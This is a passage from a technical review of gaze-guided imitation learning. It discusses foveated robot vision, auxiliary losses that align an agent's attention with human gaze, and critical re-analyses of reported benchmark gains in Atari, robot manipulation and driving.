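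The robot threaded the needle in 13 of 16 trials. A network that received only the small image picked up the thread in 15 trials but threaded the needle in 2, so it evidently lacked the detail for the last step. A network with the full-resolution image needed eight times the computation and 220 hours of training instead of 8, and it never picked up the thread. Gaze was not enough on its own. When Kim and colleagues kept the patch but removed the separation between fast and slow movements, the robot never threaded the needle.

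Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Look, Focus, Act*, adapted the idea to vision transformers, which many current robot policies use to process images. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and compares every token with every other. A regular grid of 18 by 18 small patches gives 324 tokens and about 105,000 comparisons. Chuang and colleagues instead put small patches around the gaze point and surrounded them with rings of larger ones, which gives 20 tokens and 400 comparisons. This layout reduced the computation for processing an image by 94% and the time for a training step from 833 milliseconds to 124.

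They recorded the operators' gaze with a virtual-reality headset and tried two ways of predicting it when the robot acts alone. In the first, a separate network predicts the gaze point from the current image. In the second, the policy predicts its next gaze point along with its next movements, as if the eye were another joint. The separate network takes slightly more computation and generally worked better.

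Across the six simulated tasks, the policy with the separate gaze network succeeded in an average of 73.8% of trials, against 69.5% for the fine regular grid. A coarse regular grid of 20 large patches, which takes about as much computation as the foveated pattern, reached 66.3%. With unfamiliar objects scattered around the scene, the success rates were 50.5%, 45.3% and 36.0%, in the same order. The comparison with the coarse grid is more informative because both patterns use the same number of tokens and differ only in how they distribute detail.

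On two real-robot tasks, there was no clear difference in success between the foveated policy and the fine grid, so the demonstrated benefit there is that the foveated policy needs less computation. Standard image encoders expect regular patches, so Chuang and colleagues trained their own encoders for all the policies, on only 60,000 images. They acknowledge that the regular grids might have done better with a standard encoder.

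Foveation can also cause a robot to miss an object it needs. In one task, the robot has to look from a package to a small hook at the edge of its view, but the large outer patches blur the detail it needs to find the hook. The policy that predicted its own next gaze point succeeded in 30% of trials, compared with 68% for the fine grid. In another task, pouring from a test tube, added objects drew the separate network's predicted gaze away from the tube, and success fell from 92% to 30%.

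Performance also depends on how much of the surroundings the policy can see. Pani and Yang blurred images away from the predicted gaze point and gave them to an otherwise unchanged vision-language-action (VLA) policy. A VLA policy is built on a pretrained vision-language model and turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The blurring lowered the success rate on a set of simulated tasks from 85.9% to 78.5%. Pani and Yang suspect that it removed useful context, such as the shape of the table and other places to grip an object.

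### Looking without a record of human gaze

*Gaze2Act* (2026) still takes gaze from a person while the robot works. The operator wears eye-tracking glasses, and a humanoid robot's policy receives the gaze position. The system doesn't have to predict gaze in new situations, but a person has to be there and looking. Two other robot systems from the same year keep the foveated design but don't use human gaze.

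In *FoveaVLA*, Chen, Zha and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA policy to output a box along with each set of movements. The box marks the region the robot should see in detail next, and the policy then receives a sharp crop of that region alongside the whole view. The policy learned to produce the boxes from existing robot demonstrations annotated with outlines of the gripper, the object and, where the task has one, the target area. With two external cameras that also estimate depth, the robot succeeded in 77.1% of 48 trials. A version of the same base model with a camera on the robot's wrist, the usual source of close-up detail, reached 52.1%.

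Further tests in *FoveaVLA* separate learning where to look from receiving the detail, which foveated methods normally combine. With two ordinary colour views, success was 25.0%. Training the policy to predict the boxes without giving it the crops raised this to 31.3%, and adding the crops raised it to 66.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from the extra detail. The system also tolerates imprecise boxes. On held-out data, fewer than half of its predictions overlapped the annotated box by 50% or more. It probably helps that the whole view is always available and that Chen and colleagues deliberately shifted and enlarged many of the crops during training.

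In *EyeRobot 2.0*, Hari, Kerr and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a robot where to look. One part of their system chooses which object to look at from a short list of names for each task. Its reward increases with how accurately a second part, trained by behavioural cloning, predicts the demonstrator's arm movements from the resulting view. The human contribution to gaze is thus a list of object names. The learned gaze sequence can resemble a person's, and in simulation every policy first looked at the object the robot was about to grasp. Across seven real tasks, the robot succeeded in 66.5% of trials, compared with 46.5% without foveation.

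They also scattered colourful objects around the table in three of the tasks. The robot made the right first grasp in 56 of 75 trials but completed the whole task in only 17, compared with 35 and 8 for a policy with wrist cameras. Without the added objects, the robot had completed those three tasks in 87% of trials. Most of its missed grasps came when it was looking in the wrong place.

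## Training the agent's attention to match the human's

Masks, extra channels and crops all need a gaze map while the agent acts, and a bad prediction at that moment can hide an enemy or a hook. Other methods use human attention only during training. They extract an attention map from the agent's network, measure how far it is from the human's, and add that distance to the quantity that training minimizes:

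$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda\, D(G, S).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}$ is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong action, $G$ is the target map, $S$ is the agent's own map, and $D$ is the distance between them. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the distance counts. Researchers call the added term an auxiliary loss.

Training makes many small changes to the network, each of which reduces the total a little. If two changes would improve the predicted actions equally, the one that also moves $S$ towards $G$ reduces the total more. The target map is used only during training. Afterwards, the agent receives the same images as one trained without gaze and runs without an eye tracker or gaze predictor.

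### The coverage-based gaze loss

Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, introduced an influential version called the coverage-based gaze loss, or CGL. They first compared human gaze with the saliency maps of agents that had learned six Atari games through reinforcement learning. In Breakout, the agent's map covered the places where a person would look, as well as other places. Like Guo and colleagues, they believed that a place can matter even if nobody looks at it, so they wanted a loss that penalizes an agent only for missing what the human looked at.

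The KL divergence with the human map as its first argument seemed suitable, because locations with no human gaze add nothing to the sum. By this measure, the gaze map for each game was closer to the saliency map of the agent trained on that game than to the maps of the other five agents. The difference was sometimes small, as for Phoenix, where the divergence was 3.55 from the Phoenix agent's map and 3.59 from the Ms. Pac-Man agent's.

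CGL applies the same measure to the activation map. The last image-processing layer of the network outputs a list of numbers at each location $(i,j)$. A small filter combines each list into a single score $f_{ij}$, and a softmax, the same formula that produces attention weights, turns the scores into a map that sums to one:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\exp(f_{ij})}{\sum_{k,l}\exp(f_{kl})}, \qquad \mathrm{CGL}(G,S) = \sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\,\ln\frac{G_{ij}+\epsilon}{S_{ij}+\epsilon}.$$

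The small constant $\epsilon$ is the same as before. The target map $G$ comes from a gaze-prediction network trained on the Atari-HEAD recordings. For behavioural cloning, the total loss is $(1-\alpha)$ times the action loss plus $\alpha$ times CGL. Dividing by $1-\alpha$ does not move the minimum, so this loss is equivalent to the general formula with $\lambda = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Saran and colleagues tried seven values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.9, or $\lambda$ from about 0.01 to 9.

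They tested CGL on 20 Atari games with three imitation methods: behavioural cloning, behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), and T-REX. BCO uses recordings of the screen but not of the player's actions. The agent first experiments by itself to learn which action leads from one frame to the next, then uses this to guess what the player did. T-REX learns a reward function from demonstrations ranked from worst to best, then trains an agent on that reward.

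The reported average gains were 95% for behavioural cloning, 343% for BCO and 390% for T-REX. A single game accounts for much of each average:

| Method | Demonstrations | Average gain | Game with the largest gain | Average without that game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 15 minutes | 95% | Montezuma's Revenge, from 100 to 1,200 points | 42% |
| BCO | 300 minutes | 343% | Centipede, from 184 to 8,391 points | 101% |
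| T-REX | 30 minutes | 390% | Frostbite, from 1 to 37 points | 177% |

Such a percentage can mean little. In Frostbite, an increase from 1 point to 37 counts as 3,567%, yet plain behavioural cloning scored 1,628 with half as much data. The averages also leave out games in which the plain method scored zero and CGL did not, because the percentage is then undefined. Saran and colleagues point out that this understates the benefit.

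The consistency of the gains across games is better evidence. Adding CGL to behavioural cloning raised the score in 19 of the 20 games with 15 minutes of demonstrations, and in all 20 with 300 minutes. Tuning may explain part of this. If Saran and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by game score, each CGL result was the best of seven attempts, compared with a single attempt for plain behavioural cloning. They list the need for extensive tuning as a limitation. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues re-ran CGL with behavioural cloning on 15 games, using new demonstrations, the average gain was 1.4%.

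### Attention elsewhere does have a cost

The softmax in CGL's formula forces the agent's map to sum to one, so attention in one place is unavailable for another. The formula therefore does not fit Saran and colleagues' statements that CGL has no penalty for activity where the demonstrator did not look, and that a loss making attention proportional to the human's gaze would be more restrictive.

Suppose an image is divided into four patches, and the human spends 70% of the time looking at the first, 30% at the second, and none at the other two.

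| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | |
| Agent A | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Agent B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.78 |

Agent A covers both of the human's patches in the right proportions, and gives the other half of its attention to the rest of the image. Its loss is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.35} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.15} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

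All of this comes from attention elsewhere. Agent B gives 99% of its attention to the places where the human looked, but in the wrong proportions:

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.98} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.01} \approx -0.24 + 1.02 = 0.78.$$

In general, let $m$ be the share of the agent's attention that falls on patches where the human looked. Leaving out the tiny $\epsilon$, the loss splits into two parts:

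$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,S) = -\ln m + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,S/m),$$

where $S/m$ is the agent's attention within those patches, rescaled to sum to one. The first part is the cost of looking elsewhere, and the second is the cost of the wrong proportions. For agent A they are 0.69 and 0, and for agent B 0.01 and 0.77. Both parts vanish only when the two maps are equal, so the loss does push attention to be proportional to the human's gaze.

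The direction of each training step confirms this. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of patch $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial f_i} = S_i - G_i,$$

so training lowers the score of any patch that gets a larger share from the agent than from the human. For agent A, it lowers patches 3 and 4. For agent B, it lowers patch 1, even though the human looked there most.

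If the human attention map in Breakout is entirely on the ball and an agent splits its attention equally between the ball and the paddle, the loss is again ln 2. Saran and colleagues wanted to avoid this penalty.

The loss needs some penalty for attending to places where the human did not look, because otherwise the gaze may teach the network nothing. Suppose each location had a separate score between 0 and 1, and the loss counted only low scores where the human looked. The network could then reduce the loss to zero by giving every location a score of 1.

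In a convolutional network, the penalty may also do less harm than the four patches suggest. CGL constrains only one combined score per location, but the later layers receive the whole list of numbers. The network could therefore give the paddle a low score and still pass on its position. It could also match the human map without making much use of the places the map highlights.

### GazeAct

The most extensive robot test of an attention loss is GazeAct, a dataset and training method that Pani and colleagues released in October 2026. Twenty people operated a two-armed robot by remote control, and each demonstrated 40 tasks 15 times. The resulting 12,000 demonstrations last about 30 seconds each, or some 100 hours in total. The tasks come from the home, kitchen, hospital, laboratory and sport, and include opening a rice cooker, putting a red pill in a pill case and hitting a nail with a hammer.

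The operators watched the robot's camera images on a screen while an eye tracker recorded where they looked, so the gaze positions are already coordinates in those images. But the operators saw only one view at a time, and could switch between a camera on each wrist and one above the table. The policy receives all the views at once, so it needs a target map for each.

To transfer a gaze point from one view to another, the system uses the distance to the object at that point to compute the point's 3D position. It then projects this position into the other cameras, whose locations it knows from calibration. Small errors in depth or in the pose of a wrist shift the result, so the system also matches visual details between the two images to correct the projected point. This matching reduced the average error from 2.57 image patches to 1.36 across 300 frames, measured against a person's annotations.

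The transfer often fails, for example when an object is hidden from the second camera. Over five representative tasks, it succeeded for 79% of the targets in the left wrist's view and 71% in the right wrist's. In the remaining cases the system uses a spot in the centre of the image, so a sizeable share of the human supervision for the wrist cameras contains no information about where anyone looked.

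The target $G$ is the gaze map summed within each image patch. $S$ is the set of attention weights from the policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA model from Physical Intelligence. The last layer that combines images with language compares a summary of the instruction with every patch, and a softmax turns the results into weights. For "open the rice cooker", a high weight on the cooker's button means that the network treats this patch as relevant to the instruction. The loss for each view, $\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,S)$, is added to the action loss.

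Pani and colleagues trained policies with and without the gaze loss on the same demonstrations for the same number of steps. They then ran each policy 100 times on each of 18 real tasks. Half the trials used the familiar arrangement. In the other half, they moved objects, changed how nearby things looked or added objects that the policy had not seen in training.

| | Without gaze | With the gaze loss |
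|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes | 55.8% | 66.8% |
| Changed scenes | 40.3% | 50.3% |
| All trials | 48.1% | 58.6% |

Success rose on all 18 tasks. The largest gain was 25 percentage points, for putting a cup on a plate, and the smallest was 3 points, for hitting the nail. With 100 trials per policy, many of the single-task differences could be due to chance, but chance alone would be very unlikely to improve all 18. The 95% confidence intervals for the overall success rates, 45.8% to 50.4% and 56.3% to 60.8%, don't overlap, though they account only for variation between trials and not between training runs.

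The gaze loss improved the policy by about the same amount whether or not the scene changed. It did not reduce the drop in success when the scene changed, which was 15.5 points without it and 16.5 points with it. This suggests that the gaze loss improved general skill more than resistance to distraction.

The method also worked with OpenVLA, a VLA model of a different design. On six of the tasks, average success rose from 45.2% to 55.7%. On LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to find a bowl by its location, success rose from 57.9% to 69.6%. The participants for these simulated tasks only watched recorded demonstrations, so gaze can be useful even when it doesn't come from the person controlling the robot. However, the starting point of 57.9% was low compared with an earlier study by two of the same researchers, Pani and Yang, in which a policy without gaze reached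 85.9% on these tasks. The setups differ, but the gain may partly reflect how much room the policy had to improve.

### A hint or a command

Both studies varied $\lambda$. Pani and colleagues did so on six of their real tasks, and Pani and Yang did so on four sets of simulated tasks. Pani and Yang's target maps came from a gaze-prediction network.

| $\lambda$ | Six real tasks (GazeAct) | Four simulated sets (Pani and Yang) |
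|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gaze) | 59.5% | 82.0% |
| 0.001 | 73.5% | 90.8% |
| 0.01 | 58.0% | 82.2% |
| 10 | 38.0% | 41.6% |

The lowest setting gave the best result on every real task. Ten times as much gaze supervision removed the benefit, and the highest setting left the robot worse on every task than training without gaze data. Neither study tried a value between 0 and 0.001, so the best value could be lower still.

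A simplified Breakout agent shows why the strength matters so much. Suppose the agent gives a share $s$ of its attention to the ball and the rest to the paddle, and that it plays best with an equal split. Let the action loss be $0.1\,(s-\tfrac12)^2$, so that ignoring the paddle altogether adds 0.025. The human map is entirely on the ball, which makes the gaze loss $-\ln s$. The total is

$$0.1\left(s-\tfrac12\right)^2 - \lambda \ln s,$$

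and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$s = \frac{1+\sqrt{1+80\lambda}}{4},$$

up to a maximum of 1. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the agent gives 51% of its attention to the ball, so it keeps almost the split that the task requires. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the share is 59%. From $\lambda = 0.1$ upwards it is 100%, and the agent no longer attends to the paddle, however much its play suffers.

If the demonstrations fit equally well whichever of two objects the agent attends to, the action loss is nearly the same however the agent splits its attention between them. Even a tiny $\lambda$ is then enough to make the agent favour the object that the human looked at. The brake light and the pedestrian came close to this case for the driving network that learned to brake by the light. A weak gaze loss therefore guides attention where the demonstrations leave the choice open, whereas a strong one overrides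 what they do teach. Because human gaze is incomplete and sometimes early or late, a strong gaze loss also trains the agent to copy its omissions.

Measurements of the attention weights fit this account. Pani and Yang calculated how much of the human gaze fell in the ten patches, out of 256, to which the policy attended most. The total was 19% without the gaze loss and 51% at the weak setting, a coefficient of 0.001. Even a perfect copy of the human gaze might score below 100%, because a blurred gaze map can cover more than ten patches. So the weak setting moved the policy's attention much closer to the target without making the two identical.

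The effect of the loss also depends on which layers it is applied to. When Pani and Yang applied it to the attention weights averaged over all layers instead of those of the last layer alone, success on LIBERO-Spatial fell from 95.5% to 87.0%, close to the 85.9% without gaze. Early layers may need to process the whole scene before later ones can select from it.

GazeAct's average gain was 14 points on the six real tasks in the table but 8.75 on the other twelve, so the table overstates its typical benefit. Pani and colleagues may have chosen $\lambda = 0.001$ from these results, in which case the twelve tasks give the fairer estimate. But they may equally have taken it from the earlier simulated experiments, where it had already done best.

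### Why a good value does not carry over

The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the scales of the two losses it balances, so 0.001 isn't necessarily a good setting in general. Suppose a robot policy predicts positions in metres, and its action loss is the squared error. If an engineer switches to centimetres, every error becomes 100 times larger and every squared error 10,000 times larger. $\lambda$ would also have to be 10,000 times larger to keep the same balance, even though the robot and the gaze haven't changed.

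Published values of $\lambda$ vary accordingly. *Gaze-VLM* (Pani and Yang, 2025) trained vision-language models to describe what a camera wearer was doing or would do next. It compared $\lambda$ at 0, 100 and 1,000. The middle value, ten times a coefficient that had ruined the robot policies, was best for all five models on both tasks. For one model, the similarity between predicted and reference descriptions of the next action was 0.632 without the gaze loss, 0.751 at 100 and 0.735 at 1,000.

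The action loss in that study is a penalty on predicted words, which has a different scale from a penalty on robot movements. The distance between the maps is different too, because the KL divergence has the agent's map first:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S\,\|\,G) = \sum_i S_i \ln\frac{S_i}{G_i}.$$

Swapping the maps penalizes an agent more for attending where the human didn't look than for missing places where the human did. With the human map (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), an agent that attends only to the first patch has a loss of 0.36, whereas its loss under CGL without the small constant would be infinite. Agent A's loss rises from 0.69 to infinity because it attends partly to places where the human didn't look. In practice, blurring the gaze map keeps the values finite.

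Strong supervision may also have done less harm in *Gaze-VLM* because the gaze came from the person whose actions the model had to describe. Someone about to pick up a bar of chocolate usually looks at it, so the target map and the answer point to the same object. A robot policy also has to determine how to move its arm, and the object's surroundings can matter for that.

Even a single method can need very different values of $\lambda$. GABRIL, the method of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, uses a squared difference between maps, with $\lambda = 10$ in Atari and 0.0001 in a driving simulator. A better basis for comparison would be the size of the weighted gaze term relative to the action loss during training, or how strongly each changes the network.

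### The same loss in other hands

In *Gaze Prompts*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University tested Pani and Yang's loss on a different robot. They recorded the gaze of operators who controlled the two-armed robot through a virtual-reality headset, with 200 demonstrations for each of six tasks. They used these recordings instead of the original method's predicted gaze, and kept the original coefficient. The policy was $\pi_0$, the predecessor of $\pi_{0.5}$. They compared the loss with their own method, which draws a crosshair on the robot's camera image where the operator is looking. When the robot acts alone, a small network predicts where the crosshair should go.

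| Task (50 trials per method) | Without gaze | Gaze loss | Crosshair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls of a named colour | 38% | 60% | 72% |
| Stack cubes in order | 30% | 44% | 52% |
| Clear a table | 16% | 8% | 44% |
| Fold a towel | 42% | 20% | 44% |
| Put a paper roll on a spindle | 18% | 44% | 72% |
| Catch a rolling ball | 14% | 24% | 52% |
| Average | 26.3% | 33.3% | 56.0% |

The gaze loss helped on four tasks and hurt on the two longest, whose demonstrations lasted 35 to 40 seconds, compared with 7 to 13 for the others. In towel folding, the relevant object is also a moving edge of cloth, which a map of fixed patches may represent poorly. With 300 trials per method, the average gain of seven points is near the limit of what chance could produce, and each policy comes from a single training run.

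This is a fair test of whether the method works without adjustment, but not of how well it could work. Even with the same formula, changing the kind of target can make the loss stronger or weaker. Suppose a policy spreads its attention evenly over 256 patches. If the target is a single patch, the KL divergence is ln 256, or about 5.5. If the target covers 16 patches evenly, it is ln 16, or about 2.8. A sharp gaze recording can therefore act like a larger $\lambda$ than a diffuse predicted map, and in GazeAct the benefit was gone when $\lambda$ was ten times its best value.

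The crosshair gives the policy new information while the robot acts, which the gaze loss cannot do however it is tuned. When Zhou and colleagues removed the crosshair from the bowl-stacking policy after training, success fell from 72% to 58%, about the same as with the gaze loss. Some of that drop may have occurred because the policy had been trained only on images with a crosshair.

In the ball-catching task, the operators' gaze settled on the place where the ball would arrive about 0.9 seconds before the arm started to move, on average. The ball got there about half a second after the arm started, so the operators were looking at empty table for nearly a second and a half. Training attention towards that spot gives the policy a closer view of the table's surface, whereas a crosshair marks where to put the gripper.

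## The argument that gaze protects an agent from false cues

Gaze supervision can make an agent better at a task without making it less dependent on false cues. In GazeAct, for example, changes to the scene lower the robot's performance about as much with the gaze loss as without it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues make the stronger claim that GABRIL can use gaze to keep an imitating agent from relying on confounders such as the brake light. They give a short proof for an ideal case, turn the idea into a training loss, and compare the resulting method with seven others.

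### The proof

Banayeeanzade and colleagues divide everything that determines an image into two groups. The causal factors $s$ are what an optimal agent needs for its decision, such as the state of a traffic light. The confounders $t$ are everything else, from the brake light on the dashboard to the shape of nearby buildings. The notation $\mathrm{do}(s,t)$ means that someone sets these factors to chosen values instead of waiting for them to occur. A policy $\pi$ is robust if changing only the confounders, from $t$ to $t'$, never changes how likely each action is:

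$$P(\pi(o)\mid \mathrm{do}(s,t)) = P(\pi(o)\mid \mathrm{do}(s,t')).$$

A robust driving agent would brake for a pedestrian whether the brake light was on or off.

The proof needs two premises. One is that the expert's gaze is steady, meaning that the gaze map $g$ does not change when only confounders change:

$$P(g\mid \mathrm{do}(s,t)) = P(g\mid \mathrm{do}(s,t')).$$

The other premise concerns the agent's features, the numbers that its image-processing layers produce. An encoder $\psi$ turns the image $o$ into features and a second part $f$ turns the features into an action, so $\pi(o) = f(\psi(o))$. A function $\phi$ computes the expert's gaze map from the features, $g = \phi(\psi(o))$. The premise is that $\phi$ is invertible, meaning that different features always give different gaze maps. The features can then be recovered exactly from the map, as $\psi(o) = \phi^{-1}(g)$.

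It follows that $\pi(o) = f(\phi^{-1}(g))$, which makes the action a function of the gaze map alone. Writing $h$ for that function,

$$P(h(g)\mid \mathrm{do}(s,t)) = \int P(h(g)\mid g)\,p(g\mid \mathrm{do}(s,t))\,dg = \int P(h(g)\mid g)\,p(g\mid \mathrm{do}(s,t'))\,dg = P(h(g)\mid \mathrm{do}(s,t')).$$

The middle step relies on the gaze staying steady. A confounder could affect the action only by changing the gaze map, which it does not do.

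### Knowing where but not what

The proof is valid, so any objection must be to its premises. Experts do sometimes look at confounders, but this would do limited harm if the features could still be recovered from the gaze map, because the action can change only when the map that determines it changes. If switching on the brake light changed the gaze map in 5% of cases, it could change the action in at most 5% of cases.

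Requiring the features to be recoverable from the gaze map is a much bigger problem. A driver approaching a traffic light looks at it whether it is red or green. If the gaze map is the same in both cases, the features must be the same too. They show where the driver looked but not the color of the light, so the agent must either stop at green lights or drive through red ones.

The map also contains later gaze, which may distinguish some cases but not all. A driver who sees a green light, for example, soon looks at the road beyond it. But in Breakout, whether to move left or right depends on where the paddle is relative to the ball, and players rarely look at the paddle, so the same gaze on the ball can go with opposite moves.

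Banayeeanzade and colleagues point out that an agent that always takes the same action is perfectly robust, and that an encoder that keeps only the gaze information would also produce a robust agent that plays badly. A useful encoder has to keep more information than it needs to predict gaze, so $\phi$ cannot be invertible in practice. They therefore drop the assumption that it is invertible when they design the loss, and the proof no longer applies to the agents they train.

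### The loss

In GABRIL's loss, $\phi(\psi(o))$ is simply the agent's activation map, enlarged to the size of the image. Training compares it with the gaze map pixel by pixel:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GP} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \phi(\psi(o_i)) - g_i \rVert_F^2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BC} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{GP}.$$

$N$ is the number of images with gaze data and $M$ the number of pixels in each map. The squared Frobenius norm, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$, is the sum of the squared differences over all pixels. The loss encourages strong responses where the expert looked and weak ones elsewhere.

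The agent can still tell red from green because the activation map is an average over filters. Suppose two filters respond at the traffic light, with strengths 4 and 0 when it is red and 0 and 4 when it is green. The average is 2 either way, so the map is identical, but the later layers receive both strengths, and the agent can choose different actions.

Unfortunately, the same freedom applies to the brake light. Training on the loss can reduce the responses at the dashboard to 0.1 and 0 when the light is on, and to 0 and 0.1 when it is off. The map is then almost zero there, but a later layer can multiply those small numbers by a large weight, so the agent can still use the light to decide when to brake. Because the differences are squared, faint responses also add very little to the loss. Where the expert did not look at all, a value of 0.5 in the agent's map adds 0.25 to the loss before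 averaging, and a value of 0.05 adds only 0.0025.

So the formal guarantee fails completely. It is still reasonable to expect that a false cue will be harder to learn from if the network has to keep its responses to it weak, but experiments are needed to find out whether that is enough to protect the agent.

### Fifteen games with the last action on screen

Banayeeanzade and colleagues used the confounded Atari test of de Haan and colleagues, in which a symbol on the screen shows the previous action. They trained every method on normal and confounded versions of 15 games. They trained eight networks for each method and game, and had each network play 100 times. They calculated how far the average score was above or below that of plain behavioural cloning.

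The comparison includes AGIL, CGL, ViSaRL, and gaze-modulated dropout (GMD), which earlier sections described, and two other methods that use gaze. GRIL (Thakur and colleagues, 2023, *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction*) trains one network to predict both the demonstrator's gaze and the action, and was first used to fly a simulated drone to a vehicle. The "contrastive" method (Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues, 2024, *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*) makes two altered copies of each image, one with the places the driver looked at blurred and one with everything else blurred. Training pulls the features of the original towards those of the copy that keeps what the driver looked at, and away from those of the other.

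*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) introduces OREO, a method that doesn't use gaze. OREO first trains a network to compress each image into a grid of codes from a list of 512. Similar things, such as the paddles in Pong or the carrots in Gopher, tend to get the same code. While the policy trains, OREO switches off each code with probability one half, which removes every location with that code from the features at once. The policy can't depend on any single object because that object is missing half the time. Ordinary dropout is less effective at preventing this dependence because it removes scattered units and usually leaves part of each object visible.

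| Method | Uses gaze | Average gain, normal | Average gain, confounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GABRIL | yes | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GMD | yes | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GRIL | yes | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| AGIL | yes | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| CGL | yes | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Contrastive | yes | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| ViSaRL | yes | −11.8% | −1.4% |
| OREO | no | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL with GMD | yes | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| GABRIL with OREO | yes | 21.9% | 29.3% |

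GABRIL beat plain behavioural cloning in 12 of the 15 normal games and in 14 of the confounded ones, although in one of those 14 the difference was negligible. It beat OREO only when the symbol was on the screen. In the normal games its average gain was no larger than OREO's, so gaze had no advantage there over dropping objects at random. The two methods also work better together than separately, which suggests that gaze contributes something random dropping doesn't.

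A method's gain over behavioural cloning can come both from playing better in general and from being misled less by the symbol. Comparing each method's confounded scores with its own normal scores separates the two effects. On average across the 15 games, the symbol lowered the score of plain behavioural cloning by 30%, OREO by 31% and GABRIL by 22%, whereas a robust policy would have lost nothing. GABRIL thus prevented about a quarter of the loss seen with behavioural cloning, but its score in DemonAttack still fell from 1,123 to 437.

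OREO understandably does worse. It forces the policy to learn from other objects too, but the policy can still learn to use the symbol, because the symbol is visible in about half of the training steps and nothing is hidden when the agent plays.

The test also favors GABRIL because the players apparently never saw the symbol, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe as an addition to the training images. If so, the players' gaze could not have responded to it, and the premise of steady gaze holds by construction. The test therefore shows what happens when the expert ignores the confounder completely, not how often experts do so. Distracted players also can't explain the remaining 22% loss. More likely, the agents could keep using the symbol even though they responded to it only weakly.

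### What the 179% means

On the project page, Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GABRIL's improvement over behavioural cloning was about 179% larger than that of other methods in Atari, and 76% larger in driving. These percentages compare the methods' gains with each other and are not increases in score.

The GABRIL paper does not show the calculation for the 179%, but the figures in the table fit one explanation. In the normal games, GABRIL combined with GMD gained 22.7%, against 13.0% for the best of the other methods, a ratio of 1.75. In the confounded games it gained 32.7% against 17.9%, a ratio of 1.83. The average of the two ratios is 1.79. If the 179% is this average, the gain was 79% more than that of the best other method, not 179% more. The 76% for driving does mean 76% more, because GABRIL's gain there was 1.76 times the next best.

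The ratio makes the difference in play seem larger than it is. If plain behavioural cloning scores 100 points in the normal games, GABRIL with GMD averages about 123 and the best rival 113. Without GMD, GABRIL's gain equals the best rival's in the normal games and is 1.5 times as large in the confounded ones.

### Why CGL gained so little

With 15 minutes of demonstrations, CGL gained an average of 95% in Saran and colleagues' study and 1.4% in the new comparison. Part of the difference comes from the choice of games, since the 15 games in the new comparison don't include Montezuma's Revenge, which alone accounts for more than half of the original average. But most of the difference remains on the 11 games the two studies share, where CGL gained 45% in the original study and 1.8% in the new one.

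The demonstrations also differed, with the new ones averaging 77 minutes per game. The amount of data does not explain the difference, because with 300 minutes per game the original gain on the shared games was even larger, at 70%. The starting point may matter more, since a low score is easier to double than a high one. In nine of the 11 games, plain behavioural cloning scored higher in the new study than in the original 15-minute test. In Phoenix, for instance, it scored 2,898, up from 1,060 and above the 2,194 that CGL reached in the original test.

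Tuning probably inflated the original gains. Each original score was an average over 30 episodes, with a standard error of about a tenth of the score. If Saran and colleagues kept the best of their seven gaze weights for each game, luck would add about 13% to the result even if gaze had no effect. Differences between training runs would inflate it further. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tuned the methods they compared, but they averaged over 800 episodes and eight networks, so luck would affect their results much less.

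A method can also do worse when a rival team tests it. In the driving experiment, CGL scored 37.1 and plain behavioural cloning scored 49.7. A small enough gaze weight would have made the two nearly equal, so the search may have missed a good setting for CGL, though each driving result comes from a single trained network. OREO's advantage also shrank, but much less than CGL's. On the 14 games that both studies include, OREO's average gain in the confounded version was 22% in the original paper and 10% in the new comparison.

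The average from CGL's test against false cues has the same weakness as its other averages. With the previous action printed on the screen, Saran and colleagues found that CGL scored on average 571% more than plain behavioural cloning. Most of this gain comes from one game, Hero, in which behavioural cloning scored 110 and CGL scored 10,038. Without Hero, the average gain is 100%. Their comparison of each method's scores with and without the printed action is more informative. Printing the action lowered plain behavioural cloning's score by 48% and CGL's by 34%, so CGL, like GABRIL, provided partial protection.

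### Driving, and a fifth of the gaze data

For the driving experiment, Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations of each of 10 tasks in CARLA, a driving simulator. They chose the tasks that seemed most likely to lead to causal confusion. The driving score combines how much of the route the car completes with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

| Method | Familiar routes | New routes |
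|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 49.7 | 17.0 |
| GABRIL | 57.9 | 25.6 |
| Contrastive | 54.4 | 18.0 |
| AGIL | 52.7 | 25.4 |
| GRIL | 49.6 | 25.3 |

GABRIL gained more than eight points on both kinds of route, but AGIL and GRIL did almost as well on the new routes. Adding GMD, which had helped a lot in Atari, lowered GABRIL's scores to 56.5 and 18.9.

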